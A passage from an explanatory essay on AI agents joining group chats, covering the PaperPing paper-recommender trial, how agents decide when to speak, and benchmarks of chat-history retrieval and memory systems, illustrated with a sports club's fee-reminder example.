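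One channel stopped using PaperPing after a week, almost certainly channel 15, which had chosen daily recommendations and received six. Its members had shared more papers before PaperPing arrived than the other 16 channels with published counts combined, so the agent had by far its best evidence there. A long history therefore does not guarantee that a group will want the agent. The researchers do not explain why the channel left, but a group that shares so many papers may have little use for a bot that finds more.

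### Where PaperPing failed

Most channels had little activity to draw on. Five of the 17 with published counts had no emoji reactions or comments on papers before PaperPing joined, and nine had seven shared papers or fewer. The researchers asked some groups to post a few papers to get PaperPing started. Participants in quiet channels found its recommendations less accurate, and one pointed out that the group had interests it had never mentioned in the channel.

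PaperPing's own posts were supposed to fill this gap by attracting feedback, but often they didn't. In channel 9, a small lab group, 102 posts drew three emoji reactions and no comments. An agent cannot infer from this whether members were content to read the posts or were ignoring them. Some members may not have known that their reactions affected later recommendations, even though the researchers had announced it. Others saw no point in replying to a bot that would not answer. In one channel, engagement picked up after the group's academic adviser reacted to a post.

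PaperPing was also slow to adapt when a group's interests changed, because it drew on all the papers the group had ever shared. "It's hard to branch out into super new papers," one participant said. Some members created a new channel just to signal to PaperPing that their interests had changed. Old precedents cause more serious problems when an agent uses them to decide how to behave.

In groups with varied interests, PaperPing sometimes overfitted to the most active members, treating their tastes as everyone's. One participant felt uncomfortable sharing papers outside the group's main focus, which in practice was those few members' focus. If others felt the same, the group's record would become more lopsided over time, because the people whose interests were missing from it would be the least willing to add them.

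The language model often interpreted signals from too little data. One participant complained that it was "trying to derive the conclusions when not having enough data points". Others wanted to see the actual emoji instead of the model's account of what colleagues had felt. References to old threads confused newcomers and people who had forgotten the earlier discussion. The agent could also be tactless, explaining things the group already knew. When it introduced a model that everyone in the group had been following, one participant compared this to explaining the iPhone 13 and 14 before announcing the iPhone 15.

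The most serious failure was that PaperPing could displace the conversation it was meant to join. In two channels with weak habits of engagement, its scheduled posts crowded out human activity. One of these, channel 17, became a feed of its posts even though members had chosen the least frequent setting, weekly. In at least five other channels, members checked PaperPing's posts but engaged only passively. Many of these channels had little earlier activity, and some had been created for the trial. Quiet groups may therefore be the worst place for an agent like this, since they give it the least evidence to learn from and have the fewest conversations, which regular posts can easily crowd out.

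### What does a thumbs-up mean?

PaperPing's designers decided in advance which emoji were positive, and counted a thumbs-up as interest in the paper. Their interviews had suggested that researchers use it this way. But one participant said that in their channel a thumbs-up was "more for acknowledgment", meaning only that somebody had seen the message.

Reactions are ambiguous in other settings too. *More Than React*, a study of comments on GitHub, where programmers review each other's code, found that 11.8% of reactions did not match the sentiment of the comment. The most common mismatch was a positive emoji acknowledging that someone had admitted a mistake. *"Thoughts & Prayers" or ":Heart Reaction: & :Prayer Reaction:"* (2023) found that members of CaringBridge, a site where people post updates during a health crisis, read the folded-hands symbol as prayer, thanks, "namaste" or a high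 five. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), AI agents that trained together on a shared message board came to use the thumbs-up far more than any other emoji, largely to signal that they had read a message.

A thumbs-up can be much stronger evidence that a paper is useful in one group than in another. Suppose that members of two groups each find half of all shared papers useful. In the first group, members give a thumbs-up to 40% of the papers they find useful and 5% of those they don't. A paper with a member's thumbs-up then has a 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05) chance of being useful to that member, or 89%. In the second group, members use the thumbs-up mainly to acknowledge receipt, giving it to 80% of useful papers and 60% of the rest, so the chance is 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.60), or 57%. That is hardly better than the 50% the agent would have assumed without the reaction, but PaperPing would have treated a thumbs-up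 the same way in both groups.

Wang and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn from a group's past interactions how it uses emoji. This seems feasible for reactions to papers, because an agent could check which ones tend to precede a real discussion, but it is harder for reactions to conduct. Suppose the former treasurer's first reminder got four thumbs-ups. In a club whose members also use a thumbs-up to confirm for Saturday's match, these could mean "seen it", "I've paid" or "about time somebody named them". Only the last expresses approval of naming people in public, and the late payers probably didn't react at all.

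### Interests and norms

Wang and colleagues describe Social-RAG as a way to fit an agent's messages to a group's "interests and norms". PaperPing tested these two aims very unequally, as a list of the source of each part of its behaviour shows.

| Part of PaperPing's behaviour | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Topics of recommended papers | The channel's shared papers, reactions and comments |
| Earlier threads to cite and members to tag | The channel's history, ranked by the designers' rules |
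| How often to post | Members, who chose daily, every other day or weekly |
| Tone and length | Instructions in the designers' prompts |
| Meaning of each emoji | A fixed list from the designers |
| Whether a bot should post papers there at all | The member who volunteered the channel |

Chat history determined the subject of each PaperPing message and the people it mentioned, but humans decided almost everything about how the bot behaved. During setup, the researchers asked members to choose a posting frequency that suited their channel's norms, so members had to work out the norm themselves and enter it as a setting. PaperPing kept to that schedule, and the signals it retrieved affected what it posted but never caused it to skip a post.

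The tone didn't come from the 18 channels either. In a survey before the trial, 24 of 26 members of two research channels preferred a neutral tone, and only two liked humour. The designers instructed the model to be friendly and informative, and to congratulate authors. These instructions may well have suited most academic groups, but they would have been the same in a channel whose members found congratulations embarrassing. In Wang and colleagues' terms, PaperPing's manners mostly had "category-level" grounding, which relies on what is generally true of a kind of group, while its topics were grounded in the particular group.

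PaperPing linked to old threads and tagged interested people, as researchers do. Its designers had learned about these conventions from their interviews and built them into the software for every channel. Most channels kept the agent, and one participant described it as a guest that adapted to the group's norms. This comment shows that a well-chosen set of academic conventions can fit a real lab without the agent having to learn them from the lab's history.

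PaperPing would also have had trouble learning norms because it discarded most evidence of disapproval. An agent can learn what a group likes from positive signals alone, since people share and praise things that interest them, but norms depend partly on what members would object to. PaperPing selected papers using positive reactions and a simple count of comments, and one of its prompts included an instruction that members' thoughts about an earlier paper "would not be negative". That instruction is a sensible precaution for a friendly recommendation, but in the club it would lead a model to present an awkward silence or an "ouch" as support for the treasurer's reminder.

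Some norms are also too new to be in any index, since a group that has never had an AI agent has no reactions to one in its chat history. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes an agent called Liv that joined existing groups of friends on WhatsApp and Signal. The groups had no norms for its presence beforehand, and the six main groups developed different ones, from a formal consent process to treating Liv as something to test and provoke.

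The four message variants all presented the same paper, which PaperPing had already chosen using the channel's history, so comparing them did not test whether retrieval made PaperPing better at following norms. Participants rated how clear, interesting and helpful each version was, but they did so outside the channel and after the fact, so nobody had to deal with an unwelcome post in front of colleagues. To isolate the effect of retrieval, researchers would need to compare two versions of an agent that differed only in whether they could consult the group's history, and have members judge whether each message was acceptable as well as relevant. The test would also need situations in which groups disagree about what is acceptable. Few research groups object to a relevant paper, so an agent can keep recommending them without learning what its group would object to.

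## Deciding whether and when to speak

PaperPing posted on a schedule that members had chosen, so it never had to decide whether to speak. An agent without a schedule faces that decision constantly. It has no user question to answer, so it has to recognize when there is a reason to post and write its own search query. It must also be able to post nothing after seeing the results.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that act without instructions, defines proactivity by who makes the decision. If the sports club's treasurer schedules a reminder for the first of every month, she has already decided its timing and content, even though it appears unprompted. An agent that notices three unpaid fees and considers sending a reminder has to decide both itself. Because it found the unpaid fees in the club's bank records, the chat may not contain a recent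 message to use as a query.

### Searching without a question

The choice of query can determine which messages the agent sees. Suppose it drafts "Tom, Priya and Sam still owe their subs" and looks only at the top two results of each search. The scores below are invented, but a retriever that compares meaning could plausibly rank the messages this way. The top two for each query are in bold.

| Message in the chat | Query: the draft reminder | Query: "Did anyone mind being named?" | Query: "Contact me privately about money" |
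|---|---|---|---|
| Former treasurer's first reminder | **0.9** | **0.5** | **0.4** |
| Former treasurer's second reminder | **0.8** | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| A member's "ouch" in reply to the first | 0.1 | **0.6** | 0.1 |
| New treasurer's request for privacy | 0.5 | 0.3 | **0.9** |

When the agent uses its draft as the query, it retrieves only two public reminders. A search for objections finds the "ouch" and the reminder that provoked it. A search for private handling finds the new treasurer's request, which is the most useful of the four messages.

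Searching for objections has the opposite bias. A chat that has run for years probably contains a complaint about almost everything, so an agent that looked only for complaints would hardly ever post. It would do better to run several searches and give the model all the results, along with the query that found each one. One query could describe the situation ("members who haven't paid") instead of the planned response, which favours neither posting nor silence. However, finding no objections doesn't mean the group approves, since people may have objected in private.

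### A threshold for speaking

Let *p* be the chance that a message is welcome, *b* the benefit if it is, and *c* the cost if it isn't. If silence is worth zero, the expected value of speaking is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is positive when

*p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

If an unwelcome reminder does four times as much harm as a welcome one does good, then *b* = 1, *c* = 4 and the threshold is 0.8. The agent should stay silent unless it is at least 80% confident that the reminder is welcome.

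The earlier calculation for the club also produced a figure of 0.80 (0.804 before rounding), which was the probability that the model would write a public reminder given the messages it had retrieved. It measured how well a reminder fitted the record, not whether members would welcome one. An agent that mistook it for the probability that members would welcome a reminder would post, because 0.804 is above 0.80.

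Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, apply a version of this rule to assistants that serve a single user. They separate the chance that the user needs help from the chance that the user would accept it, and the assistant speaks if

*p*<sub>accept</sub> ≥ *C*<sub>FA</sub> ÷ (*C*<sub>FA</sub> + *p*<sub>need</sub> × *C*<sub>FN</sub>)

*C*<sub>FA</sub> is the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>FN</sub> is the cost of failing to help. When need is certain, the threshold is the same as in the simpler rule. If there is an even chance that the club needs a reminder, for example because the late payers may have already made arrangements with the treasurer, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 4 ÷ 4.5, or about 0.89.

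The rule can make decisions worse if the probabilities are inaccurate. Fu and colleagues tried it on a model they had not calibrated, so suggestions given an 80% chance of acceptance could have quite a different true rate. A fixed threshold of 0.5 achieved an F1 score of 80.7%, compared with 70.3% for the formula above and 46.8% for a threshold based on costs alone. The full formula did better, at 86.6%, only after they had trained and calibrated the model.

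Chat history could help most with estimating *p*, since it shows how members reacted to similar messages. It would help less with *b* and *c*, because bank statements would be needed to show whether reminders brought in money, and a member who felt humiliated may not have shown it in the chat. Even perfect records couldn't establish how much embarrassment a paid fee is worth, so someone has to choose that ratio, which is 4 here.

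The simple rule also treats staying silent now as never speaking, though the agent could still speak later. Tang, Cao and colleagues therefore include the value of waiting in the value of silence, and they treat asking a question as a separate action. If *p* is 0.85, posting the reminder is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25, so the simple rule favors posting. But if the agent could ask the new treasurer privately, with a penalty of 0.05, and her answer would settle the matter, asking would be worth 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. If *p* were only 0.3, asking would still be worth 0.25, while posting would be worth −2.5. An answer has information value only if it could change what the agent does.

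In their framework, a large benefit does not outweigh a lack of permission. An agent must verify that it has permission and may not infer it from behaviour. Therefore, even though the club accepts reminders from its treasurer, a bot would not be authorised to send them.

### Reactions to messages nobody sent

A chat history contains reactions only to messages that people sent. Tang, Cao and colleagues call this "selective feedback". An agent that makes a poor suggestion gets feedback when people reject it, but one that stays silent gets no evidence of whether they needed help. An agent that learns only from observed acceptances will favour moments when people accept help easily and may overlook other people who would have benefited.

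Human tact distorts the record in a similar way. Imagine a club with 200 occasions for a public reminder. On 100 easy occasions, when the late payers were already joking about it, 90% of reminders would have been welcome, and the treasurer sent 90. On 100 awkward ones, only 10% would have been welcome, and he sent 10. The history contains 100 reminders, of which about 82 were welcome. An agent that estimated *p* from these would get 0.82, just above the threshold, but the true figure across all 200 occasions is 50%. The agent could avoid this error if it could tell the easy occasions from the awkward ones, but the treasurer may have held back because of something he heard in the changing room, which the chat history wouldn't show.

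Inverse propensity scoring, which Fu and colleagues use in training, can correct this kind of bias. It divides each outcome by the probability that someone would have sent the message. The 81 welcome reminders from easy occasions count as 81 ÷ 0.9 = 90, and the one welcome reminder from an awkward occasion counts as 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. The total is 100 out of 200, which is the correct 50%.

The method needs those probabilities, but no chat app records how likely the treasurer was to post. The method also fails if the probability of posting is zero, because there are no outcomes to reweight. An agent could log its own probabilities, but it would then sometimes have to post when it expected to be unwelcome. Tang, Cao and colleagues accept such exploration only when it is ethical and safe, which would rule out naming debtors at random to see who minds.

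### Testing when models speak

Researchers can fill some of this gap by asking people about messages that nobody sent. *When Should AI Chime In?* did this with a benchmark called PITCH. Its 89 participants held 35 typed conversations in groups of two to four, discussing research or planning a trip or event. Afterwards, they wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped. In 1,091 judgments, members of each group then marked the best point in the conversation for a message and the range of points they would accept, or said that it should not appear at all. For 77% of the messages, there was at least one point that everyone who judged the message found acceptable.

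The researchers gave these messages to 15 language models, in 28 configurations, and asked when to post them. In the live version, a model saw the conversation one turn at a time and could not take back a decision to post. Lay people who had not taken part in the conversations did the same task.

| | Chose a participant's ideal point | Chose a point some participant would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
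| Lay people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Models, with the full transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% |

The models' most common mistake was posting too early. In the live version, 46.4% of their placements came too early for every participant, and only 1.0% came too late. Lay people were too early 39.7% of the time. Of the models' justifications for posting, 92.8% cited only the message's relevance to the current turn, and 0.14% explicitly considered waiting. The best configuration, a version of Gemini 3.6 Flash, chose an ideal point 32.8% of the time, and some models already do better than lay people on that measure.

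PITCH offers little evidence about messages a group would never want, because participants wrote the messages to be helpful. Only 44 of the 1,091 judgments were that a message should not appear.

*ProACT* tests the choice between speaking and silence more directly. The agent looks for eight kinds of breakdown, such as a conflict, a forgotten constraint or a discussion repeating itself. Of the benchmark's 3,244 decision points, 2,444 come from real GitHub discussions and meetings and 800 are synthetic. Language models proposed the labels, and two doctoral students reviewed the unclear cases. Half the points call for silence. At those points, GPT-5.4 replied 39.3% of the time with ProACT and every time without it.

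That comparison favors ProACT because the baseline just generated the next message. In a real chat, an agent should also stay silent far more than half the time. If the same rate held in a conversation of 100 messages with five good openings, the agent would interrupt about 37 times when it should have stayed quiet. The right moment was often debatable, though, since the language model that judged the results accepted 65.2% of the baseline's replies at points labelled for silence.

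In *GroupGPT*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a small model to determine whether to speak. It processes the latest 20 messages and selects either silence or one of five kinds of contribution, including emotional support and correcting a fact. A larger model writes the message only if the small one selects a contribution. They built a dataset for the small model, MUIR, with 2,000 training segments and 500 test segments from nearly 50 real group chats. GPT-4o labelled the segments, and three people corrected the labels in the test set.

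The best small model chose correctly between speaking and silence 83.4% of the time, close to the human evaluators' 86.4%. GPT-4o, prompted but not trained on the dataset, scored 58.0%, slightly worse than random guessing at 59.3%. Shen and colleagues attribute the low scores of large models to caution, and they deliberately favoured intervention in their labels so as not to miss chances to help. GPT-4o's score therefore doesn't show that it has no sense of timing, and in a group that dislikes interruptions, its caution might be the better policy.

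Groups can need different thresholds. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh et al., 2025) tested AI mediators in six negotiation scenarios, with language models playing the parties. Its "socially intelligent" mediator speaks when its score for how urgently the conversation needs help passes a preset threshold. When the parties were competitive, the study's measure of agreement rose by 10.65% with this mediator, 7.01% with a simpler one and 6.83% with none. When the parties tended to avoid conflict, it rose by 13.25% with the same mediator and 17.49% with none. These are averages over only 30 simulated negotiations each, but they suggest that the same readiness to speak helped competitive groups and hindered those that avoided conflict.

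*Jarvis*, the spoken agent, waits to see whether people correct themselves. It compares what people say in a meeting with a document they have shared, and speaks only if it detects a problem on two turns and nobody has fixed it. In synthetic conversations, it stepped in for 91% of missing facts and 77% of false statements. It stayed silent in 97% of cases where the speakers resolved the problem themselves, compared with only 16% without the waiting mechanism.

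Jarvis can also raise a virtual hand and wait for permission. Of 23 people who tried Jarvis in live meetings, 10 preferred it to raise a hand, 5 preferred it to speak directly and 8 said it depended. Raising a hand leaves the final decision to the group, so the agent's estimate of *p* can be less accurate.

These systems differ in what they could see and in how researchers decided whether they had chosen well:

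| System or test | What the model saw | Basis for judging its timing |
|---|---|---|
| PITCH | The current conversation | Participants' own judgments |
| ProACT | The current discussion | Language models, with some human review |
| GroupGPT | The last 20 messages, or 50 when writing a reply | GPT-4o's labels, with human corrections |
| ProMediate | The current simulated negotiation | Changes in the simulated parties' agreement |
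| Jarvis | The current meeting and a shared document | Errors and gaps that researchers had planted |

None of these tests shows whether an agent can follow local norms, because the models had no access to the group's earlier history. MUIR comes closest, since its random split may have put segments from the same chat in both the training and test sets. A model could have learned a group's habits from those segments, but the labels came from GPT-4o's judgment of when to speak, not the members'. An agent could do well on all five tests and still post the club's reminder, because the fees are unpaid, nobody has dealt with them in the chat, and the chat is quiet.

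### Forecasting the replies

*SCRAG* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does use a community's past to predict how people on X will reply to a real or hypothetical post. The paper suggests that public relations staff could use it to avoid misunderstandings. A proactive agent could check its drafts in the same way.

SCRAG searches for past posts similar to the new one and collects the replies to them. It groups these replies by meaning and political outlook. It then gives a language model examples from each group, along with recent news, and asks it to reply as a member of that group would. It predicts more replies from larger groups. Searching with a draft is less risky here because the system uses the similar posts only to find the replies, which are its evidence. In the club example, the search would find the old reminders and return the "ouch" that someone sent in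 reply.

Sun and colleagues tested SCRAG on 30 posts in each of six scenarios. Its predictions matched the emotions of the real replies 10.2% better on average than predictions from simpler prompts, and they covered 11.8% more of the range of opinion. These gains are useful but modest, and SCRAG's database was built from four collections of roughly 68,000 to 137,000 posts each, far more history than a club of 20 people has.

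SCRAG is also poorly suited to detecting silent disapproval. It generates a preset number of replies, so it cannot predict that nobody will answer, and its test posts all had 30 to 60 real replies, which excludes posts that people ignored. In a small group, an awkward silence may be the most likely response to a tactless reminder. An agent could reasonably withhold a message because SCRAG predicts angry replies, but it should not post just because SCRAG predicts friendly ones.

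### Making silence the default

Developers can also make it harder for an agent to speak by accident. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, has a mode for Discord, Slack and Telegram groups in which messages that don't mention the agent reach it as background. The agent can update its memory, but any text it produces stays private unless it calls a separate tool to send a message. In the older pattern described in the documentation, the agent had to answer "NO_REPLY" to stay silent, so a model that omitted the code could post an unwanted message. If the model mistakenly omits the tool call in the new mode, it posts nothing, which is safer when an unwelcome message does more harm than a missed one.

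The mode does not help the model judge when a message would be welcome, and the example settings give the model up to 50 recent messages, too few to include reminders from 14 months ago in most active chats. But it separates writing a message from sending it, so developers can search for objections or forecast replies between the two steps. If developers also kept the unsent drafts, they could occasionally show some to willing members and ask whether the members would have welcomed those messages, as PITCH did. The answers would supply some of the outcomes missing from the chat history.

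## Finding the right messages among many speakers

An agent can take an objection into account only if its search finds the objection. This is harder in a group chat than in Wikipedia, which is written for strangers, because group members write for people who already know the context.

### Why chats are hard to search

Many chat messages make sense only in their thread, so a search for messages about money would probably miss the "ouch" in reply to the former treasurer's reminder. One remedy is to index stretches of conversation instead of single messages. In their test on real group chats, Hu and colleagues used overlapping windows of ten messages, starting a new one every five messages, so a quick reply usually shared a window with the message it answered. Windows help less when several conversations run at once and a reply comes 30 messages later.

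The same word can also mean different things to different members. In the sports club, the treasurer uses "subs" for subscriptions and the team captain uses it for substitutes, so a search for unpaid subs could return "need two subs for Saturday". Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *GroupMemBench*, give the example of "token", which means a unit of text to people who work on language models and a login credential to people who design computer systems. To choose the right sense, a retriever may need information about who wrote the message and who is asking.

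In a group chat, who wrote a message can matter as much as what it says. "Just name them, it's quicker" is close to a ruling from the new treasurer, but probably a joke from a member who owes money himself. Wikipedia readers, by contrast, seldom need to know which editor wrote a sentence.

Members also disagree, and a system that summarizes their chat may keep only the majority view. Suppose 15 members agree to public reminders and Priya changes the subject. "The club agreed to public reminders" is a fair summary, but it leaves out Priya, the member a public reminder is most likely to upset.

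### Keyword search against memory systems

Yang and colleagues built their benchmark around these difficulties. They had GPT-5 write 120,000 messages of workplace chat, 30,000 for each of four industries, with 6 to 18 participants per industry. Each question comes from a particular participant, and the right answer can depend on who is asking. GPT-5 answered the questions using what each system retrieved.

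| System | Combining several messages | Ambiguous terms | Questions about the asker | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 40.1% | 14.2% | 40.8% | 43.2% |
| Embedding search | 36.3% | 21.7% | 46.9% | 38.0% |
| Mem0 | 22.0% | 11.3% | 20.4% | 25.7% |
| MemGPT | 22.5% | 20.8% | 28.6% | 28.2% |
| A-Mem | 35.2% | 26.4% | 46.9% | 35.1% |
| HippoRAG | 39.6% | 30.2% | 42.9% | 39.7% |
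| Hindsight | 42.3% | 37.7% | 40.8% | 46.0% |

Of the memory systems (the last five rows), only Hindsight scored higher overall than BM25. Its lead comes almost entirely from ambiguous terms, where it scored 37.7% against BM25's 14.2%. The overall figures also include questions whose answers are not in the chat, where the correct response is to say so. Without those questions, Hindsight's average would be about 40%.

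These scores do not show how often the systems would fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept a question only if a baseline retrieval system had failed to answer it. When the baseline succeeded, they had a language model make the question harder and tried again. The index also labelled each message with its author's role and the stage of the project, and at least some questions quoted those labels, which helped BM25. A club's chat would not have such labels.

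One published example shows how the systems lose track of speakers. A compliance officer posted that he needed Finance and Data Engineering to agree on formatting rules, and later asked whose agreement he needed. BM25 ranked his post second and embedding search ranked it seventh, and GPT-5 answered correctly from either set of results. A-Mem's top three results all came from a data analyst who had posted repeatedly on the same topic, and the model gave no answer. HippoRAG found similar requests from two colleagues, and the model merged their lists, adding people the compliance officer had not mentioned. Mem0 had reduced other messages to notes such as "Phase is Risk: Formatting Inconsistencies", which contained no request.

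In the club, the same kinds of error could lead an agent to assume that Priya tolerates public reminders because one talkative member does, or to combine several members' remarks into a rule that none of them proposed.

Yang and colleagues found that failed searches caused most wrong answers. Depending on the system, the search missed the necessary message for 41% to 79% of questions, while the model received the message but still answered wrongly for 7% to 24%. Questions with ambiguous terms were the exception. Nearly every system answered fewer than 40% of them correctly even with the right message in the prompt, so better search alone would not solve the problem of interpreting a term like "subs".

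### Norms and their exceptions

Workplace chats have job titles and project names that help show who is responsible for what. *SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026) uses 43 synthetic groups that mostly lack these cues. They consist of friends, relatives, hobbyists or acquaintances, with 4 to 30 members each. Every group has at least one norm that some member does not accept. Such members often show this indirectly, by going quiet or deflecting. In one group, neighbours normally raise issues in their chat before contacting the council, and a test question is whether that norm applies to everyone.

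The club's agent needs to answer similar questions about fee reminders. The benchmark's questions are easier because they include the norm, so a system only has to find the exception.

Owolabi compared four memory systems with two ways of keeping the original messages. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers in every case, and scores range from 0 to 1.

| What the model received | Norms and exceptions | Who said what | All questions |
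|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Retrieved original messages | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Output of four memory systems | 0.20–0.44 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.12–0.18 |

The memory systems did badly at tracking who said what, partly because they stored statements under the wrong person. If Sarah says something about Mike, some systems record it as a fact about Sarah or about the group. Owolabi built a variant that files each fact under the person it concerns, and it scored 0.78 on attribution.

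A second variant records dissent by linking a member to the norm they do not share. It scored 0.70 on questions about group decisions, compared with 0.57 to 0.62 for the four memory systems, and 0.46 on norms and exceptions, compared with 0.44 for the best of them. There were only 54 questions about norms, so that last difference amounts to one question, and the confidence intervals for group decisions overlap. The evidence for recording whom a statement concerns is therefore much stronger than the evidence for recording dissent this way.

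GPT-4o-mini is also an old model. *SPEAKERMEM-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-5.6-luna, and the score for the whole history rose from 0.37 to 0.77. HippoRAG, which Owolabi had not tested, scored 0.73, compared with 0.52 for embedding search and 0.41 for BM25. Memory systems can therefore outperform plain search, although Mem0 still scored only 0.25. Owolabi had rejected questions that a keyword search could answer, which may explain why BM25 did so much worse here than on GroupMemBench.

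### Keeping speakers apart

Zheng and colleagues' own system, SpeakerMem-R1, keeps two tracks. One stores every message word for word with its speaker, time and channel. The other stores records that a language model derives from the messages, some about individuals and some about the group, including its norms and their exceptions. Each derived record links to the messages that support it, and later updates do not erase earlier records.

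A derived record also has separate fields for who provided the information and whom it concerns. If Tom writes that Priya hates being named in public, the source is Tom and the subject is Priya. An agent about to name Priya can then find the record under her name and see that the claim is second-hand.

For a question about everyone, SpeakerMem-R1 looks up each member in turn instead of taking the top *k* results for the whole group. In the club, where four members write 75% of the messages, the top ten results of an ordinary search could easily all come from those four. When SpeakerMem-R1 finds nothing for a member, it gives the model an explicitly blank entry for them, so the model has less reason to assume that the member agrees with the others.

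At its best, the system answered 47.9% of questions correctly on GroupMemBench, 69.2% on SocialMemBench and 61.9% on *EverMemBench* (2026), which tests collaboration across several connected groups. It beat the best competing retrieval or memory system by 3.3, 12.4 and 9.4 percentage points, respectively. Removing either track lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks.

Those figures come from runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but with GPT-5.6-luna, BM25 beat SpeakerMem-R1 on GroupMemBench by 46.2% to 42.7%. Across the three benchmarks, SpeakerMem-R1 used about 9,700 tokens per question, including those used to build its memory, while BM25 used about 1,300. SpeakerMem-R1 also needs a reliable list of members, which is awkward to maintain in a chat where people change their display names or join and leave.

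### Finding a precedent and using it

Even a perfect search would not guarantee a suitable message, because the model still has to act on what it finds. GroupAssistBench, Hu and colleagues' benchmark of real group chats, measures these two steps separately. Of its 2,395 questions, 1,374 are direct questions about the chat history, and 1,021 are requests for help with no single right answer.

In one group planning a trip, the request was for a reminder about booking tickets and travel costs. A good reply had to use details that were not in the request: it had to count all nine travellers, mention that one of them wanted a window seat, and give the current departure date.

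EverMemOS beat full context on recall but scored well below it on requests (0.247 against 0.431). Part of that gap comes from EverMemOS declining to answer, which it did in 25 of the 60 replies that human annotators checked.

The direct questions and the requests might have needed different facts, so the researchers also tracked 497 facts that appeared in both. EverMemOS recalled 66% of these facts when asked directly, but it used only 65% of those recalled facts when responding to requests that called for them. Models given the whole history recalled 47% to 70% of the facts and used 73% to 85% of the ones they recalled.

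Of the facts that memory systems did not use, 64% were already in the prompt. The search had missed the other 36%, often because the request did not name them. When a question named the same facts, four of the six systems found 84% to 100% of them.

Models used a smaller share of the facts in their prompts when the request came from a real group member than when researchers had generated it. The shares were 30% and 51% with memory systems, and 58% and 71% with the whole history. The generated requests tended to be about the same subject as the fact, whereas members asked for what they wanted. An agent posting unprompted has no request to point it towards a relevant norm, so it may do even worse.

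This also explains why GroupMemBench attributed most errors to search, while GroupAssistBench found a large problem after the search step. A direct question specifies what the model should look for in its prompt, whereas a request like "Write a reminder about the fees" gives no sign that a preference about privacy is relevant.

Hu and colleagues tried two additions to the memory systems. The first, relational evidence refinement, groups retrieved items about the same people, events or decisions, arranges them to show changes and conflicts, and adds related items that the search missed. The second, assistance constraint binding, turns retrieved facts into conditions on the reply. It records whom each condition affects, when the condition applies and an exact quotation that supports it. A program checks the quotation against the source before the condition reaches the model.

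| Score on requests | Original | With related evidence | With constraints | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EverMemOS | 0.247 | 0.265 | 0.279 | 0.291 |
| xMemory | 0.203 | 0.225 | 0.242 | 0.249 |
| LightMem | 0.139 | 0.202 | 0.163 | 0.209 |

LightMem gained the most from extra evidence because its searches missed the most evidence. The other two systems usually had the facts already and gained more from constraints. Even with these additions, all three scored well below plain BM25 (0.370), so the additions are more useful for diagnosing errors than for justifying the use of these systems.

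In the club, the first addition could bring together the former treasurer's reminders and his successor's request for privacy. The second could turn her request into a condition, such as "contact members privately about unpaid fees", and attach her words to it. Without that condition, an agent might retrieve her message and still write a public reminder, because her message is one item among many and the agent's task is to get the fees paid.

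Developers should therefore check separately whether a precedent reached the prompt and whether it changed the draft. Hu and colleagues selected their requests by having a model answer each one with and without the group's history, and keeping only those where the history improved the answer. A developer could test a single precedent the same way, removing the new treasurer's message to see whether the draft changes.

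Stored preferences can influence a message too much. *BenchPreS* tests whether models hold back a user's stored preferences when social or institutional norms make them inappropriate in a message to a third party. Even leading models struggled to do this, and those that followed preferences most closely also over-applied them more. If the club's members like jokes about missed goals, an agent that applied this preference everywhere might joke about Priya's debt.

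GroupAssistBench covers only part of what the club's agent would need. Its scoring penalises replies that break an explicit agreement or a constraint a member has stated, but not those that break a norm nobody has written down.

### When to use the whole history

Giving the model the whole history produced better replies on GroupAssistBench than searching did, but cost more. With GPT-5.6-terra, a question used about 52,000 tokens on average and cost 10.9 cents with the whole history, compared with about 11,000 tokens and 2.5 cents with BM25 search.

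The extra 8 cents hardly matters when someone has asked for help. But an agent that considers speaking after every message adds that cost each time, even if it stays silent. In a chat with 100 messages a day, full context would cost about $11 a day and BM25 about $2.50. A small model could cheaply make the first decision about whether to speak, as in GroupGPT, and pass only the promising cases to a larger model with more of the history.

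Memory systems have an upfront cost because they process the chat in advance. Setting up EverMemOS for the 50 groups cost $706. At the prices Hu and colleagues paid, it would have taken 11,138 questions to become cheaper than full context, and it also gave worse help.

Whether to search a chat history depends on its length as well as on price. The histories in SocialMemBench average only about 6,800 tokens per group, so there is little reason to search them. Those in GroupAssistBench range from about 2,900 to 973,000 tokens. If the club's members sent 20 messages a day in total, at SocialMemBench's average of 40 tokens each, the messages from the 14 months since the former treasurer left would come to about 340,000 tokens.

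A model may accept that much text and still use it poorly. Owolabi cites an EverMemBench result in which Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered 26.5% of questions requiring several pieces of evidence when given the full conversation, and 88.4% when given just the relevant passages. A perfect search would therefore be far better than full context on such questions, but real searches are imperfect, so full context can still give better results.

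If a chat is too long to include in full, developers could include all messages from recent months and search the rest, returning each match with its author and thread.

Norms are another reason for developers to include as much history as is practical. On SocialMemBench, using retrieved messages scored higher than using the whole history on who said what (0.82 against 0.75), but lower on norms and their exceptions (0.44 against 0.59). The sample is small, but the difference is plausible, since an exception may not resemble the norm it departs from. It is even harder to retrieve evidence that something didn't happen. A search for public reminders in the club's chat returns the two that the former treasurer posted, but it can't show that nobody posted another for 14 months, a gap that a model with the dated history could notice.

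## Inferring a norm from retrieved messages

Suppose the club's agent has searched well, and its prompt contains the former treasurer's two public reminders, the "ouch" that followed the first, and the new treasurer's request that members contact her privately about money, all with dates and authors. The agent still has to work out the norm, and these messages fit several. Perhaps anyone can name late payers publicly, and the new treasurer just prefers not to. Perhaps only a treasurer can. The former treasurer might have been breaking a norm that the others were too polite to enforce, or the norm might have changed after he left. A public reminder from a bot would be acceptable only in the first case.

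### Precedents in plain view

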